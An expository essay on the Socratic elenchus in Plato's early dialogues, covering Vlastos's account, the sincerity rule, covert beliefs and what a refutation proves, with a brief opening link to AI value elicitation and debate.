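# The Socratic elenchus as a precedent for clarifying values by refutation

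## How Socratic refutation works

The Socratic elenchus is a way of questioning people about how to live. A questioner asks someone for an opinion on a moral matter, gets agreement to a few further opinions, and then shows that these lead to a conclusion that contradicts the first. The Greek word *elenchos* can mean a test or a refutation, and scholars of Socrates usually use it to mean a refutation. Socrates (469–399 BC), an Athenian philosopher who wrote nothing, uses this method repeatedly in Plato's early dialogues.

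If someone shows you in this way that your moral commitments conflict, you may have learned what you value, or the questioner may have led you to a conclusion that other questions would not have. Plato's readers still disagree about which of these happens in the dialogues. The same problem arises in psychology experiments that confront people with conflicts in their own values, and in AI researchers' proposals for systems that would question people about those values and for AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them.

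### The character and his mission

We know about Socrates only through other writers, chiefly Plato and to a lesser extent Xenophon, Aristophanes and Aristotle (Scott 2002, *Does Socrates Have a Method?*). Scholars therefore separate the historical man from the character in Plato's early dialogues. Wolfsdorf, in the survey chapter *Socratic Philosophizing*, counts thirteen of these dialogues and uses the name "Socrates", without qualification, for the character. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, adds part of the *Meno* and gets fourteen. Because Plato wrote the answers as well as the questions, a young man's "Certainly" to a doubtful premise is poor evidence that a real young man would have agreed. The dialogues are good material for studying how such an argument can go, but much weaker evidence of how people respond to one.

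Socrates explains why he questions people in the *Apology*, Plato's version of his defence speech at the trial that ended in his death. In Benson's retelling, the oracle at Delphi told Socrates' friend Chaerephon that no one was wiser than Socrates. This puzzled Socrates, who knew he was wise about nothing, great or small, but believed the god could not lie. He looked for a counterexample by questioning politicians, then poets, then craftsmen, and found that they all thought they knew things they did not know. He concluded that the wisest human being is the one who, like Socrates, understands that his wisdom is worthless. He also took the oracle as a command to keep examining anyone with a reputation for wisdom, and to show those who lacked it that they lacked it. Many of these men ended up angry and embarrassed, and Socrates thinks their anger, rather than the official charges, put him on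 trial.

Benson finds two aims in this mission. Socrates wants to learn from the people he examines if they are wise, and to persuade them of their ignorance if they are not. By Benson's count, Socrates talks to 34 people in the Socratic dialogues and examines 21 of them on some claim to wisdom. None of these claims holds up, but only seven of the 21 people come away persuaded of their ignorance, which is a modest record by the mission's own standard.

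The examination often begins with the question "What is F?", where F is courage, piety, temperance or another quality that many people and actions can share. Socrates wants to know what the quality is, not how a dictionary would define the word. Benson compares the question to a scientist's "What is water?", to which the answer is H2O. A good answer must fit all F things and only those, and explain what makes them F. Even a long list of pious acts fails because it doesn't explain why they are pious. Socrates presses the question because he expects anyone with knowledge of courage or piety to be able to say what it is without self-contradiction.

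### Vlastos's five steps

Modern discussion of how these examinations work starts from an article that Gregory Vlastos published in 1983, "The Socratic Elenchus". Vlastos defined the elenchus as a search for moral truth by adversary argument, under two conditions. The parties debate a thesis only if the answerer asserts it as his own belief, and they count it as refuted only if its negation follows from the answerer's own beliefs. Wolfsdorf sets out the five steps into which Vlastos divided the procedure:

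1. The answerer asserts a thesis, *p*, which Socrates thinks false and means to refute.
2. Socrates gets the answerer to agree to further premises, *q*, *r* and so on.
3. Socrates argues from these premises and does not argue for them.
4. Socrates argues, and the answerer agrees, that the premises entail not-*p*.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that not-*p* is true and *p* false.

The answerer must believe what he says because, as Vlastos read the exercise, it has two purposes. Socrates wants to discover how every human being ought to live and whether the particular person he is questioning lives that way. If that person defends a position only for the sake of argument, his answers don't help Socrates find out how he lives.

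### Temperance and quietness

In *Charmides*, Plato sets a conversation of this kind in a wrestling school. Charmides, a much admired youth from a grand family, has been having headaches. Socrates says he knows a cure, a leaf that works only together with a charm. The charm consists of "fair words" that implant temperance in the soul. Critias, the boy's cousin and guardian, replies that Charmides is already the most temperate of human beings. To find out whether Charmides needs the charm, Socrates proposes to ask him what temperance is, reasoning that anyone who has temperance must have some opinion about it.

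The Greek word is *sophrosyne*, which translators render as "temperance" or "sound-mindedness" and which takes in self-control and a kind of self-knowledge. Charmides hesitates. Then he says that temperance is doing things in an orderly and quiet way, such as walking in the street or talking, and that in a word it is quietness. Reduced to its skeleton, as Wolfsdorf reduces it, the refutation runs like this:

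- Thesis (*p*): temperance is quietness.
- First premise (*q*): temperance is always admirable.
- Second premise (*r*): quietness is not always admirable.
- Conclusion (not-*p*): temperance is not quietness.

The logic is sound. If temperance and quietness were the same, whatever is true of one would be true of the other, but here something is true of temperance and not of quietness.

Socrates spends almost no effort on *q*. He asks whether temperance is noble and good, and Charmides says yes. For *r* he gives many examples. He asks whether it is better, at the writing-master's, to write the same letters quickly or quietly, and Charmides says quickly. The same goes for reading, playing the lyre, wrestling and boxing. In running and leaping, quickness is good, and slowness and quietness are bad. Socrates then moves from the body to the mind, where it is better to learn, teach, remember, understand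 and deliberate quickly than quietly and slowly. Charmides agrees to every item, usually in a word or two.

Critics have objected that most of these examples are comparisons. They show that quick writing is better than quiet writing, but quiet writing could still be admirable. Gerasimos Santas pressed this objection in 1973, and Tsouna (2022) answers it at length in *Charmides' First Definition of Sôphrosynê*. Charmides grants that the quiet performance is bad outright only in running and leaping. One bad case is enough for the short version above, though, since *r* is only the claim that quietness is not always admirable.

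A second complaint is that Socrates' examples mostly concern a different sense of "quietness" from the one Charmides seems to mean. Tsouna explains that the Greek term ranges from calm and unobtrusive behaviour to slowness and sluggishness. Charmides seems to mean the composed bearing that good Athenian families taught their sons, while Socrates' examples are mostly about slowness. In the Greek, Charmides also says only that temperance is "a sort of" quietness. He could have replied that slow handwriting has nothing to do with what he meant, but neither he nor anyone else in the dialogue raises this objection.

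Tsouna nevertheless thinks the argument is better than its reputation. She supplies two premises that Socrates leaves unspoken: that temperance is among the most admirable things there are, and that an admirable way of acting must be at least as admirable as the contrary way. With these premises, the comparisons refute the claim that temperance is quietness, because a quietness identical with temperance should never be less admirable than quickness. The repair succeeds as logic but is more awkward as a description of an elenchus on Vlastos's terms, since Charmides can hardly have agreed to a premise he never heard.

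Halfway through, Socrates also makes a faulty inference. He argues that, where the body is concerned, quickness is more temperate than quietness because temperance is good and quickness is better than quietness. This does not follow, since many good things are not temperance. Tsouna grants that the step is fallacious and observes that Charmides accepts it because he answers too fast, which is itself slight evidence against the superiority of speed. Socrates' conclusion is milder than his examples. He says that on this argument temperance is not quietness, and that even if as many fine actions were quiet as quick, the quiet life would be no more temperate than its opposite. Tsouna reads the mildness as good teaching because it leaves Charmides willing to try again, but she is less sure that he has grasped the central point.

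### Perplexity, and the questioner who says he does not know

In Plato's dialogue, Charmides tries again, proposing that temperance is modesty. Socrates refutes this by citing Homer's line that modesty does a needy man no good. Charmides then offers "doing our own business", a phrase he has picked up from someone, evidently Critias. When this fails too, Critias grows angry at how the boy has handled it and takes over answering Socrates. Critias later sees that his admissions imply that a man could be temperate without knowing it. He says he would rather take back any of them than accept that, and starts again with the claim that temperance is self-knowledge. The conversation ends without a definition.

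Refutation can leave people in *aporia*, the perplexity of someone who no longer knows what to say on the matter. Plato describes Critias catching it from Socrates as one person catches a yawn from another, then trying to hide it because he is ashamed to be stuck in front of others. In Benson's survey, some answerers revise their first answer and others offer a new one. The general Laches says that he cannot put what he knows into words, Charmides says at one point that he does not know, and the religious expert Euthyphro walks off.

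Socrates claims not to know the answers himself. When Critias suggests that he could agree if he wanted to, Plato has Socrates answer that he inquires "just because I do not know". Critias later accuses him of trying to refute him instead of following the argument. Socrates replies that he refutes Critias for the same reason he would examine himself, a fear of thinking he knows something when he does not. Many readers have taken such remarks as ironic, but Richard Kraut, in a reply to Vlastos that Wolfsdorf summarises, takes them as sincere.

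The early dialogues partly support the denial. Socrates never claims in them to have reached an adequate final result, as John Cooper observes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), although Socrates plainly thinks that he and his companions make progress. But a questioner can lack knowledge and still have opinions. In Vlastos's first step, Socrates targets the thesis because he already believes it is false. He may not know what temperance is and still be fairly sure, before he asks about handwriting, that it is not quietness.

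### One method or several

Vlastos wrote as if there were a single procedure, but a number of scholars have come to doubt this. Harold Tarrant studied the uses of *elenchos* and related words in the dialogues before the *Republic* and found that they seldom describe what Socrates does and that they belong to contests between rivals. He prefers *exetasis*, "examination", the *Apology*'s word for testing how much somebody knows, which also suits a questioner who presents himself as a friend. Charles Young was not persuaded, as he distrusts conclusions drawn from word counts. On Wolfsdorf's account, Young suspects that *exetasis* is only the polite term for the same interrogation when the other party is not a rival.

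Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky object to the idea that Socrates refutes in a uniform way. They point to passages where he refutes a proposed way of deliberating rather than a belief about virtue. They also cite a passage, from a dialogue that Plato may not have written, where he attacks a view for its bad results without showing it to be false. They argue that Socrates fits his approach to the person and the occasion. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith go furthest, arguing in a chapter of Scott's 2002 collection that there is no such thing as "the Socratic elenchos" and that nothing in Plato's text compels scholars to group the arguments under one heading. In their view, Socrates does what anyone trying to argue well does. Benson, by contrast, maintains that the examinations of reputed wisdom share a form, a strategy and an assumption about what knowledge requires, though he grants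 that Socrates has other ways of philosophising, such as speeches and myths.

Benson's and Vlastos's accounts of the elenchus agree on most steps. Socrates asks a question, and the answerer commits himself to *p*. Further questions bring out *q*, *r* and *s*, which entail not-*p*. Benson concludes only that *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* cannot all be true. In Vlastos's fifth step, Socrates goes further and declares *p* false. Vlastos called the question of what entitles Socrates to do this the problem of the elenchus.

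Scholars disagree about whether Socrates has a single method, but nobody disputes that he repeatedly gets a person to commit to a claim, collects further agreements through short questions, and derives a conflict from what the person has said. Most accept that he is testing the person along with the claim, though Wolfsdorf thinks that in the search for definitions Socrates cares mainly about the definitions. They also disagree about what the conflict establishes and what Socrates wants it for.

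Charmides gave up his thesis that temperance is quietness, and there are three accounts of what happened to him. He may have gained knowledge, since he can now see that temperance is not quietness and that he admires some things that are not quiet. He may have gained only perplexity, having lost one opinion without acquiring a better one. Or an older and cleverer man may have extracted a concession from him with a series of leading questions. Plato gives each account some support in the boy's last speeches. Charmides says he cannot tell whether he has temperance, since even Socrates and Critias are unable to discover what it is. He adds that he does not believe Socrates about that. He also offers to let Socrates charm him every day, and his guardian promptly orders him to do so.

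## Whether the answers are the answerer's own beliefs

If Charmides came away with knowledge, or even with honest perplexity, he must have meant what he said. Someone who agrees out of politeness, and then hears that his answers conflict, has learned nothing about what he values, because he can drop any of those answers without giving up anything he believes. Socrates guards against this by requiring the answerer to say only what he believes, which scholars call the sincerity rule. Krishna (2014) notes in *The Morality of Common Sense* that almost all commentators agree Socrates imposes this rule. He also waives it more than once, and in the *Gorgias* he tells a man that the man already believes what he is denying.

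### How Socrates states the rule

In the *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his old friend Crito has come to persuade him to escape. Socrates wants them both to reason from the principle that one must never do wrong, even in return for a wrong. He warns Crito not to agree to this "contrary to your belief", because few people hold the view or ever will. Crito says that he does hold it. Krishna points out that Socrates needed to ask because it would be natural for Crito to humour a man who is about to die. If Crito had done so, he would have been giving up the escape for a principle he did not share.

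In the *Protagoras*, Socrates asks Protagoras, a celebrated sophist (a travelling teacher who took fees), whether justice is pious and piety just. Protagoras thinks the question needs a distinction, but offers to say yes if Socrates wants. Socrates refuses. He says he has no interest in testing an "if you want", because "It's you and me I want to put on the line."

Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian in the *Gorgias*, claims that the good and the pleasant are the same. When Socrates asks whether he really thinks so, he replies that he says it to keep his account consistent. Socrates tells him that he is no longer properly searching for the truth if he speaks contrary to what he thinks. Kambo (2022), in *Socratic Rhetoric*, contrasts such a speaker with a doctor who overcharges. The doctor may still heal his patients, but a speaker who hides what he thinks is no longer taking part in the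 discussion, even though he keeps answering.

Callicles has in effect described how to make oneself irrefutable, by watching for the contradiction and choosing whichever answer avoids it. The general Laches instead says what he believes. After he has agreed that courage is wise endurance, Socrates asks him whether a man who dives into wells without any skill is braver than a skilled diver. Laches says yes, and asks what else anyone could say. Nothing, Socrates replies, if that is what he thinks, and Laches confirms that it is. His answer contradicts his definition, since the unskilled diver's endurance is the more foolish, but he has found out that he admires a kind of daring the definition leaves out. He would have missed this if he had protected the definition by answering as Callicles did.

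Benson argues that Socrates requires only that the answerer believe a premise. When Socrates comments on whether a premise may stand, he appeals only to what the answerer believes. Benson also finds no other property that all the premises share. Some are not self-evident, some go against common opinion, and some are not Socrates' own beliefs. Anyone can meet the requirement of belief, and Socrates means to question everyone, young or old, citizen or stranger. If Benson is right, sincerity matters a great deal, because a premise the answerer does not believe has no other qualification.

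### Where Socrates lets the rule go

Soon after refusing to let Protagoras answer "if you want", Socrates asks him whether a man who acts unjustly can be temperate in doing so. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to agree, though many people say it. Socrates asks whether he should direct his argument at those people or at Protagoras, and Protagoras suggests those people. Socrates agrees, saying it makes no difference to him whether the opinion is Protagoras' own, provided that Protagoras gives the answers. He says he is chiefly testing the argument, although the questioner and the answerer may be tested too.

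Benson tries to reconcile this passage with the rule. Protagoras taught that man is the measure of all things, so if many people hold an opinion, he seems committed to its truth by an inference too obvious for him to miss. On this reading, he believes the opinion and is merely ashamed to admit it. But the doctrine is usually taken to mean that an opinion is true *for* the person who holds it, which would leave Protagoras free to think otherwise, and nobody in this conversation mentions the doctrine. It is simpler to accept that Socrates has relaxed the rule. The questioning can still show whether a common opinion is consistent, but it no longer shows Protagoras much about himself. Beversluis (2000), in *Cross-Examining Socrates*, adds that this arrangement is bad for the answerer, who volunteers to defend a losing position because Socrates assumes that the opinions of the many are muddled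 or false.

In the first book of the *Republic*, the sophist Thrasymachus declares that injustice is virtue and wisdom, and justice their opposite. Socrates says he must pursue the argument as long as Thrasymachus is saying what he really thinks. When Thrasymachus asks what difference that makes, Socrates replies, "It makes no difference". Scholars often cite this as a plain breach of the rule, but on Benson's ingenious reading it is not one. Socrates wants to show that a just life is more profitable than an unjust one, and he had hoped to use as a premise that justice is virtue. Thrasymachus has just denied that premise, so Socrates must first derive it from other things that Thrasymachus accepts. On this reading, Thrasymachus need not believe the claim under attack, that injustice is virtue, but he must still believe the premises that Socrates brings against it. The argument will show at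 once that he is inconsistent if he is sincere about injustice, and the later arguments will do so if he was only being provocative.

This explains why Socrates raised the matter of sincerity and then dropped it, but it gives up half of Vlastos's definition, which required the answerer to believe the thesis as well as the premises. Thrasymachus's next move is harder to accommodate. After losing the exchange, he says he will nod yes or no, as people do to humour old women telling stories. Socrates asks him not to answer against his own opinion. Thrasymachus replies that he will do so to please Socrates, since Socrates will not let him make a speech, and Socrates carries on. From that point, Thrasymachus's belief in the premises is also in doubt.

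Callicles withdraws from the argument in stages. After insisting that the good and the pleasant are the same, he says that of course he thinks some pleasures are better than others, as everybody does, and that he has been granting Socrates points as a joke. Socrates begs him not to joke or give random answers contrary to what he thinks. A little later, Socrates asks whether he agrees on another point. Callicles says he doesn't, and is going along with it to finish the argument and please his guest Gorgias, the visiting teacher of rhetoric. When Socrates concludes that discipline is better for the soul than licence, Callicles says that he doesn't care about any of this and has been answering only for Gorgias' sake. He tells Socrates to question someone else or answer his own questions. Gorgias wants to hear the rest, so Socrates answers his own questions. He asks whether the pleasant and the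 good are the same, and replies that they are not, as he and Callicles have agreed.

Krishna separates two demands that scholars usually treat as one: that the answerer say what he believes, and that he not say what he does not believe. A silent answerer satisfies only the second. Krishna thinks no one in the dialogues resorts to silence, but Callicles comes close. His refusal to answer is more honest than the answers he gave to oblige Gorgias, and it shows Socrates where he stops agreeing. Socrates is entitled to some of what he then claims on Callicles' behalf, since Callicles did say, somewhat heatedly, that everyone ranks pleasures. The argument that follows may be good, but Socrates answers his own questions for long stretches of it.

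### "You already believe this"

Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric in the same dialogue, holds that suffering injustice is worse than doing it. Socrates replies that Polus and everyone else in fact believe the reverse, which Polus denies. Earlier, as Kambo notes, Polus had made the same charge against Socrates, saying that Socrates agreed with him and wouldn't admit it. Each man claims to know what the other really believes, but they try to prove it differently. Polus uses ridicule and appeals to what everybody says, while Socrates says that he will have achieved nothing unless he can produce Polus himself as a witness.

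Vlastos called a belief covert if a person holds it without knowing, because it follows from other things he believes. *Socratic Philosophizing* sets out the large assumption that Vlastos ascribed to Socrates to explain his confidence about Polus. On this assumption, anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its denial, so Socrates only has to find the beliefs Polus already holds that refute him. Kraut objected that it would be astonishingly arrogant to expect to keep finding such beliefs however often the answerer changed his premises. He thought Socrates relied on something more modest, his experience that people's moral beliefs are somewhat fixed. Vlastos conceded that there was no evidence outside the *Gorgias* for the assumption he had ascribed to Socrates. On Kraut's version, "you already believe this" is a prediction that there are things Polus will not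 take back when pressed.

Benson agrees with Vlastos that Socrates stretches the notion of belief to include whatever follows from what a person thinks he believes or is disposed to act on. He then asks why Socrates would still need to argue. If Polus already believes that doing injustice is worse than suffering it, but says the opposite, he is inconsistent from the start, and Socrates could just point this out. Instead, Socrates spends several pages deriving the hidden belief from things Polus grants. Benson infers that the answerer must also recognise that he holds a belief before Socrates can use it as a premise. The answerer need not say so aloud, since Socrates wants him to see his own confusion and does not need the audience to see it.

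The recognition condition also resolves an apparent clash with the sincerity rule. Polus sincerely denies a claim that Socrates says he believes. On Benson's reading, Socrates allows that Polus believes both the claim and its denial. A person does believe whatever he thinks he believes, but he may also have beliefs he does not know about.

People's conduct sometimes gives others good grounds for telling them what they believe. In the *Republic*, Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus make a powerful case for injustice while saying they do not accept it. Socrates says he would not trust them if he had only their words to go on, but he knows how they live. Krishna cites this as a case in which Socrates rightly looks past what people say about themselves. Socrates has no such evidence about Polus. By Benson's own account, Polus neither thinks he has the belief Socrates ascribes to him nor is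 disposed to act on it. Socrates ascribes it to him only because it follows from other things he accepts.

What follows from a person's beliefs is a poor guide to what else they believe. As Benson says, if people believed whatever followed from their beliefs, each of us would have an infinite number of beliefs, most of which we would never notice. The same rule would also give Polus a belief that Socrates does not attribute to him. Let *p* be Polus' thesis that suffering injustice is worse than doing it. Polus also grants *r*, that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, and Socrates argues that *r*, with further premises *q*, entails not-*p*. But then *p* and *q* together entail not-*r*. The rule therefore implies that Polus covertly believes doing injustice is *not* more shameful, just as it implies that he covertly believes doing it is worse. Socrates presents only the latter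 as Polus' real opinion. Callicles later complains that Polus should never have granted *r*, and attributes the concession to shame.

So the claim describes Polus only if, once he sees the conflict, he keeps *r* and gives up *p* because he finds that he cares more about *r*. Recognition in Benson's sense is a step towards this, but Polus might recognise either that a conclusion follows from what he has said or that he believes it. He recognises only the first. He grants that the conclusion holds by this argument, and Kambo observes that he admits defeat without being convinced. When Socrates draws out its implications for the use of rhetoric, Polus calls the result absurd. If "you already believe this" was a forecast, it had not come true by the end of the conversation.

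Even if Polus had been convinced, that would not have shown that the belief was his own, since people in experiments have defended answers they never gave. Socrates sets a higher standard in the *Meno*, after leading a slave through a geometry problem. He says that the opinions were the slave's own but have only just been stirred up, as in a dream, and that they would become knowledge if someone asked him about the same things repeatedly and in different ways. Knowledge requires more than belief, but repeated questioning also makes sense as a test for a covert belief. A view is probably the person's own if it reappears when another questioner approaches it differently, but Socrates examined Polus only once, using one line of argument.

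### Vague, borrowed and improvised answers

The answerer often lacks the definite beliefs that all this supposes he has. On his second attempt at a definition, Laches says that courage is endurance of the soul, and he then accepts Socrates' suggestion that it must be wise endurance. Benson thinks that, on the stretched notion of belief, Laches probably believed it was wise endurance before the conversation started, but what Laches thought he believed was confused and indefinite. The questioning has shown that his opinions about courage were never properly formed. That is worth knowing, but it helps him less than finding a clash between two settled values would, because he cannot yet say what he would give up by rejecting either view.

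Charmides' third definition of temperance, "doing our own business", is an even weaker example of an answerer stating his own belief. Benson describes him as grasping at straws, unsure whether he believes the phrase or even understands it, but holds that he *thinks* he believes it, and that this is enough for Socrates. Plato's text hardly supports even that, since Charmides only asks Socrates to consider whether the person he heard it from was right. Socrates says that what matters is whether it is true, not who said it. When the definition fails, Charmides slyly suggests that its author may not have known what he meant. The failure bothers Critias, the author, but not Charmides, who has lost nothing of his own.

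Other answerers are more attached to their claims. By Benson's count, speakers explicitly present roughly half of the answers to Socrates' "What is F?" questions as what they think. Some also defend a thesis through several refutations, as Protagoras does when he holds that courage and wisdom are distinct. Brickhouse and Smith had wondered to what extent anyone can have believed a definition he gives up so quickly, but this worry fits Charmides' later attempts better than it fits Protagoras.

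Krishna argues that scholars have misunderstood what Socrates is asking for. "What do you believe?" can mean "What is it that you believe?", which calls for a report, or "What are you to believe?", which calls for a decision. Before Charmides' second attempt to define temperance, Socrates tells him to look into himself. Charmides answers with an observation about people in general, that temperance makes them ashamed and bashful, and concludes from this that temperance is modesty. He seems to have formed the belief there and then. Krishna compares this to the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that, when asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than search your mind for a stored opinion. On this view, the sincerity rule requires the answerer to make up his mind and stand by the result.

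In many of the conversations, the answerer is better described as forming a view in response to the question than as reporting one he already held. This changes what he can learn from being refuted. If Charmides had been reporting a long-held view, a contradiction would have shown him something about the values he had been living by. If he made up the view when asked, the contradiction concerns an opinion a few minutes old, and a different question might have produced a different one. Krishna accepts that such opinions are fragile, and thinks repeated questioning is good for people partly because it turns passing inclinations into stable beliefs. This would mean that the questioning helps form the values it is supposed to uncover.

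### Beversluis's charge

Beversluis thinks much of the answerers' sincerity is a fiction. The people Socrates questions do not know what to expect. Most are told only to avoid long speeches and say what they believe, and "Some are not even told that." They may dissent at any step, but they don't, because each proposition looks like a truism, and by the time they see its use it is too late. In the central passage of his case, which Krishna quotes, Beversluis says that assent ranges from a firm "Certainly" to a grudging "It seems so", and that Socrates treats every degree alike and continues despite his partner's misgivings. Beversluis does not count qualified assent as assent. He also doubts that the propositions people accept under questioning are the beliefs they brought with them.

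A person can also agree sincerely to something he has not understood. McPherran, reviewing *Cross-Examining Socrates*, mentions that Euthyphro, the religious expert, gives merely verbal agreement to Socrates' principles of definition. Euthyphro accepts without hesitation that piety is the same thing in every pious action. But when asked what it is, he answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting his father. He agreed sincerely, but he cannot have understood the principle. The sincerity rule does not protect him when Socrates reminds him of the principle and holds him to it.

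McPherran finds the case about assent convincing, though he thinks Beversluis sometimes goes too far in defending the answerers, including Euthyphro. Poster (2001), in another review of *Cross-Examining Socrates*, accepts the picture of a Socrates who often argues to win, but wishes Beversluis had asked why Plato wrote him that way. Plato may have given Socrates weak arguments on purpose, to show what was wrong with the method. If so, Plato also wanted readers to notice the sulky nods and the answers given to please Gorgias, and it would be a mistake to explain them all away.

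Krishna replies to Beversluis that a half-hearted answer is still an answer, just as a reluctant move in a serious game of chess still counts. Socrates is more generous than a chess opponent, since he lets people take moves back. This is a persuasive defence of Socrates' fairness. Charmides offered a definition, and Socrates was free to test it however doubtfully the boy had put it forward. But a chess player who loses through a reluctant move learns that the move was bad, and little about what he values. When the questions are about the answerer's own values, a questioner who ignores reluctance loses some of the evidence about them.

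## What a contradiction proves about a moral claim

A sincere answerer can still be unsure how to resolve a contradiction. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is whatever pleases all the gods, then agrees to other claims that conflict with this definition. Socrates concludes that the definition is false and asks for another. Cooper, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the contradiction does not prove the definition false. It means that at least one of Euthyphro's statements is false, and all of them could be, but it does not show which. Euthyphro could keep the definition and take back a premise instead, an option Socrates rarely considers.

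A contradiction between a thesis *p* and premises *q* and *r* does not by itself prove that *p* is false. There are eight combinations of true and false for the three claims, and the contradiction rules out only the one in which all three are true. *p* is true in three of the remaining seven.

Socrates sometimes notices that a contradiction does not show which claim is false. In the *Protagoras*, Protagoras accepts that temperance and wisdom are distinct parts of virtue and that each thing has only one contrary. These claims conflict because folly turns out to be the contrary of both temperance and wisdom. Socrates asks, "Then which statement are we to give up?" Potter (1993) observes in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Protagoras could logically drop either one, yet Socrates goes on to conclude that temperance and wisdom are the same.

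Socrates is bolder in the *Gorgias*, where he ends one refutation of Polus by asking whether he has not proved his own claim true. This was Vlastos's main evidence that Socrates thinks he can prove moral claims by refuting people. It led Vlastos to the problem of the elenchus, which is what entitles Socrates to claim a proof when nobody in the argument has given a reason for the premises.

On a constructivist reading, the elenchus can establish that a particular moral claim is true or false. On a non-constructivist reading, it can show only that the answerer's claims are inconsistent. Someone who finds a conflict among his own values can therefore learn which of them is mistaken if the constructivist reading is right, but otherwise he learns only that something is mistaken.

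### Vlastos's solution and his retreat

Vlastos thought Socrates had an answer for anyone who kept the thesis and dropped a premise. As *Socratic Philosophizing* sets it out, the answer combines the assumption behind Socrates' confidence about Polus (A) with a second one (B), and Vlastos drew a conclusion from the two:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
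- **B.** Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent.
- **C.** Therefore, Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

C is supposed to follow from A and B. If one of Socrates' moral beliefs were false, then by A he would also have true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. But by B they are consistent, so none of his moral beliefs can be false. Socrates believes the premises he uses against people, so if C is right, those premises are true, and so is the conclusion not-*p*. An answerer who saves *p* by dropping *q* only delays this result, because by A he has other true beliefs that entail not-*p*.

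Socrates never argues for A or B in the dialogues. Vlastos thought Socrates had learned both from experience, since people who denied his moral views had always turned out to contradict themselves, and those views had never been refuted.

A is a very strong claim about human beings, and Potter shows how easily it could fail. Suppose I have one false belief and just one true belief that refutes it, and I don't know which is which. I may resolve the contradiction by giving up the true one. My beliefs are then consistent, but I still hold the false one and have no belief left that refutes it. For A to hold, people would have to be unable to lose the true beliefs that refute their false ones, however carelessly they revised the rest.

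In a 1984 article, Brickhouse and Smith asked how experience could have taught Socrates A, the claim that false moral beliefs always come with true ones that refute them. Through questioning, he could discover that someone's beliefs conflict, but not which of them are true, so no number of refutations could teach him A. Kraut had similarly objected that Socrates could confirm A only if he had already sorted true moral beliefs from false ones, in which case he would not need A.

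Brickhouse and Smith also found a gap in the derivation of C. Under A, the true beliefs that refute a false moral belief need not be moral beliefs. Suppose a man believes that fathers ought to beat lazy sons and that nobody ought to make another person worse. These two moral beliefs are consistent, and they conflict only when we add the non-moral belief that beating makes sons worse. So a man's moral beliefs can be consistent, as B requires of Socrates, while one of them is false and A is still true.

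The obvious fix is to widen B to cover every non-moral belief Socrates might use as a premise. Brickhouse and Smith thought it wildly unrealistic to suppose that his questioning had made such a large set of beliefs consistent. Ronald Polansky, replying to Vlastos in 1985, was less troubled by this, since Socrates could say that his non-moral premises had never clashed with his moral ones either. Polansky instead questioned what Socrates would gain from refuting people. Vlastos had called the elenchus a search for moral truth. But if Socrates already believes the premises, and all his moral beliefs are true, he learns nothing new by deriving not-*p* from them and is only passing on results he already has.

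Vlastos quickly conceded that only the *Gorgias* supports A, and he came to treat it as Plato's "gift" to Socrates in that one dialogue. On this revised account, Plato saw that the elenchus needed a justification and supplied A, but he soon recognised that no experience could support A and lost faith in the method. In the earlier dialogues, Socrates simply argues as other philosophers do. He picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the answerer's beliefs, that he sees no serious risk of the answerer dropping them to save the thesis.

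Even with the theory gone, the problem remains. In a 2007 article, Santana set the *Gorgias* aside and still found that in the *Crito*, the *Euthyphro* and the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates claims to have shown a thesis false and expects the other person to abandon it. If Santana is right, Socrates draws the disputed conclusion in dialogues where, on Vlastos's revised account, he has no special theory to justify it.

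### How far each claim falls

Kraut thinks Socrates didn't need to argue for his premises. Every argument starts from premises that nobody has argued for, and anyone who demands a reason for each premise, and then a reason for that reason, will never finish. Many of Socrates' premises, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites, are compelling on their face. He would reconsider a premise if given a good reason to doubt it. Until then, Kraut says, he can treat his argument as a proof, even if he has inconsistent beliefs on some other matter.

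On this view, a refutation counts against the thesis when the answerer has better reason to believe the premises than the thesis. Suppose, for illustration, that his credence in the thesis *p* (his estimate of the probability that it is true) is 0.7, and that his credence in each of the premises *q* and *r* is 0.9. Suppose also that the three claims are independent of one another, though real moral beliefs seldom are. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.567. Socrates now shows him that they cannot all be true. He has to rule out that possibility and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so his credence in *p* becomes (0.7 − 0.567) ÷ (1 − 0.567), or about 0.31. His credence in each premise also falls, but only to about 0.77. He now has good reason to think that *p* is false, although all he has learned about it is that it conflicts with two claims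 he trusted more.

If he starts with a credence of 0.8 in each of the three claims, each credence falls to about 0.59. He knows that at least one claim is false, yet each still looks more likely true than false. He should be less sure of all three, and he has no reason to single out the thesis. Someone who is nearly certain of the thesis should doubt the premises instead, which is the opposite of what Socrates wants.

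| Credences in *p*, *q*, *r* before | Credences after |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.31, 0.77, 0.77 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.87, 0.49, 0.49 |

The refutation multiplies the odds on the thesis *p* by the probability that the premises *q* and *r* are not both true. When each premise has a credence of 0.9, that probability is 0.19, so odds of 7 to 3 in favour of *p* become about 4 to 9. How far the odds fall depends entirely on how confident the answerer is that both premises are true. Constructivists therefore need to say why he should trust the premises more than the thesis.

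### What could make the premises more credible

Polansky suggests that Socrates argues from reputable opinions, those that most people or the wise accept. The historian Xenophon, who knew Socrates, reports that he proceeded "from the most generally accepted opinions". Vlastos had rejected this idea, partly because Socrates never describes his premises that way and partly because his conclusions are so unpopular. Polansky answers both points well. Socrates wants the answerer's own opinion, so announcing that everyone else agrees with a premise would defeat his purpose. And very ordinary premises can have strange consequences, as they do in his argument with Polus. But an opinion's good reputation is weak evidence on moral questions. Most Athenians accepted slavery, and so did Aristotle, so an argument from reputable opinions could have used the acceptability of slavery as a premise.

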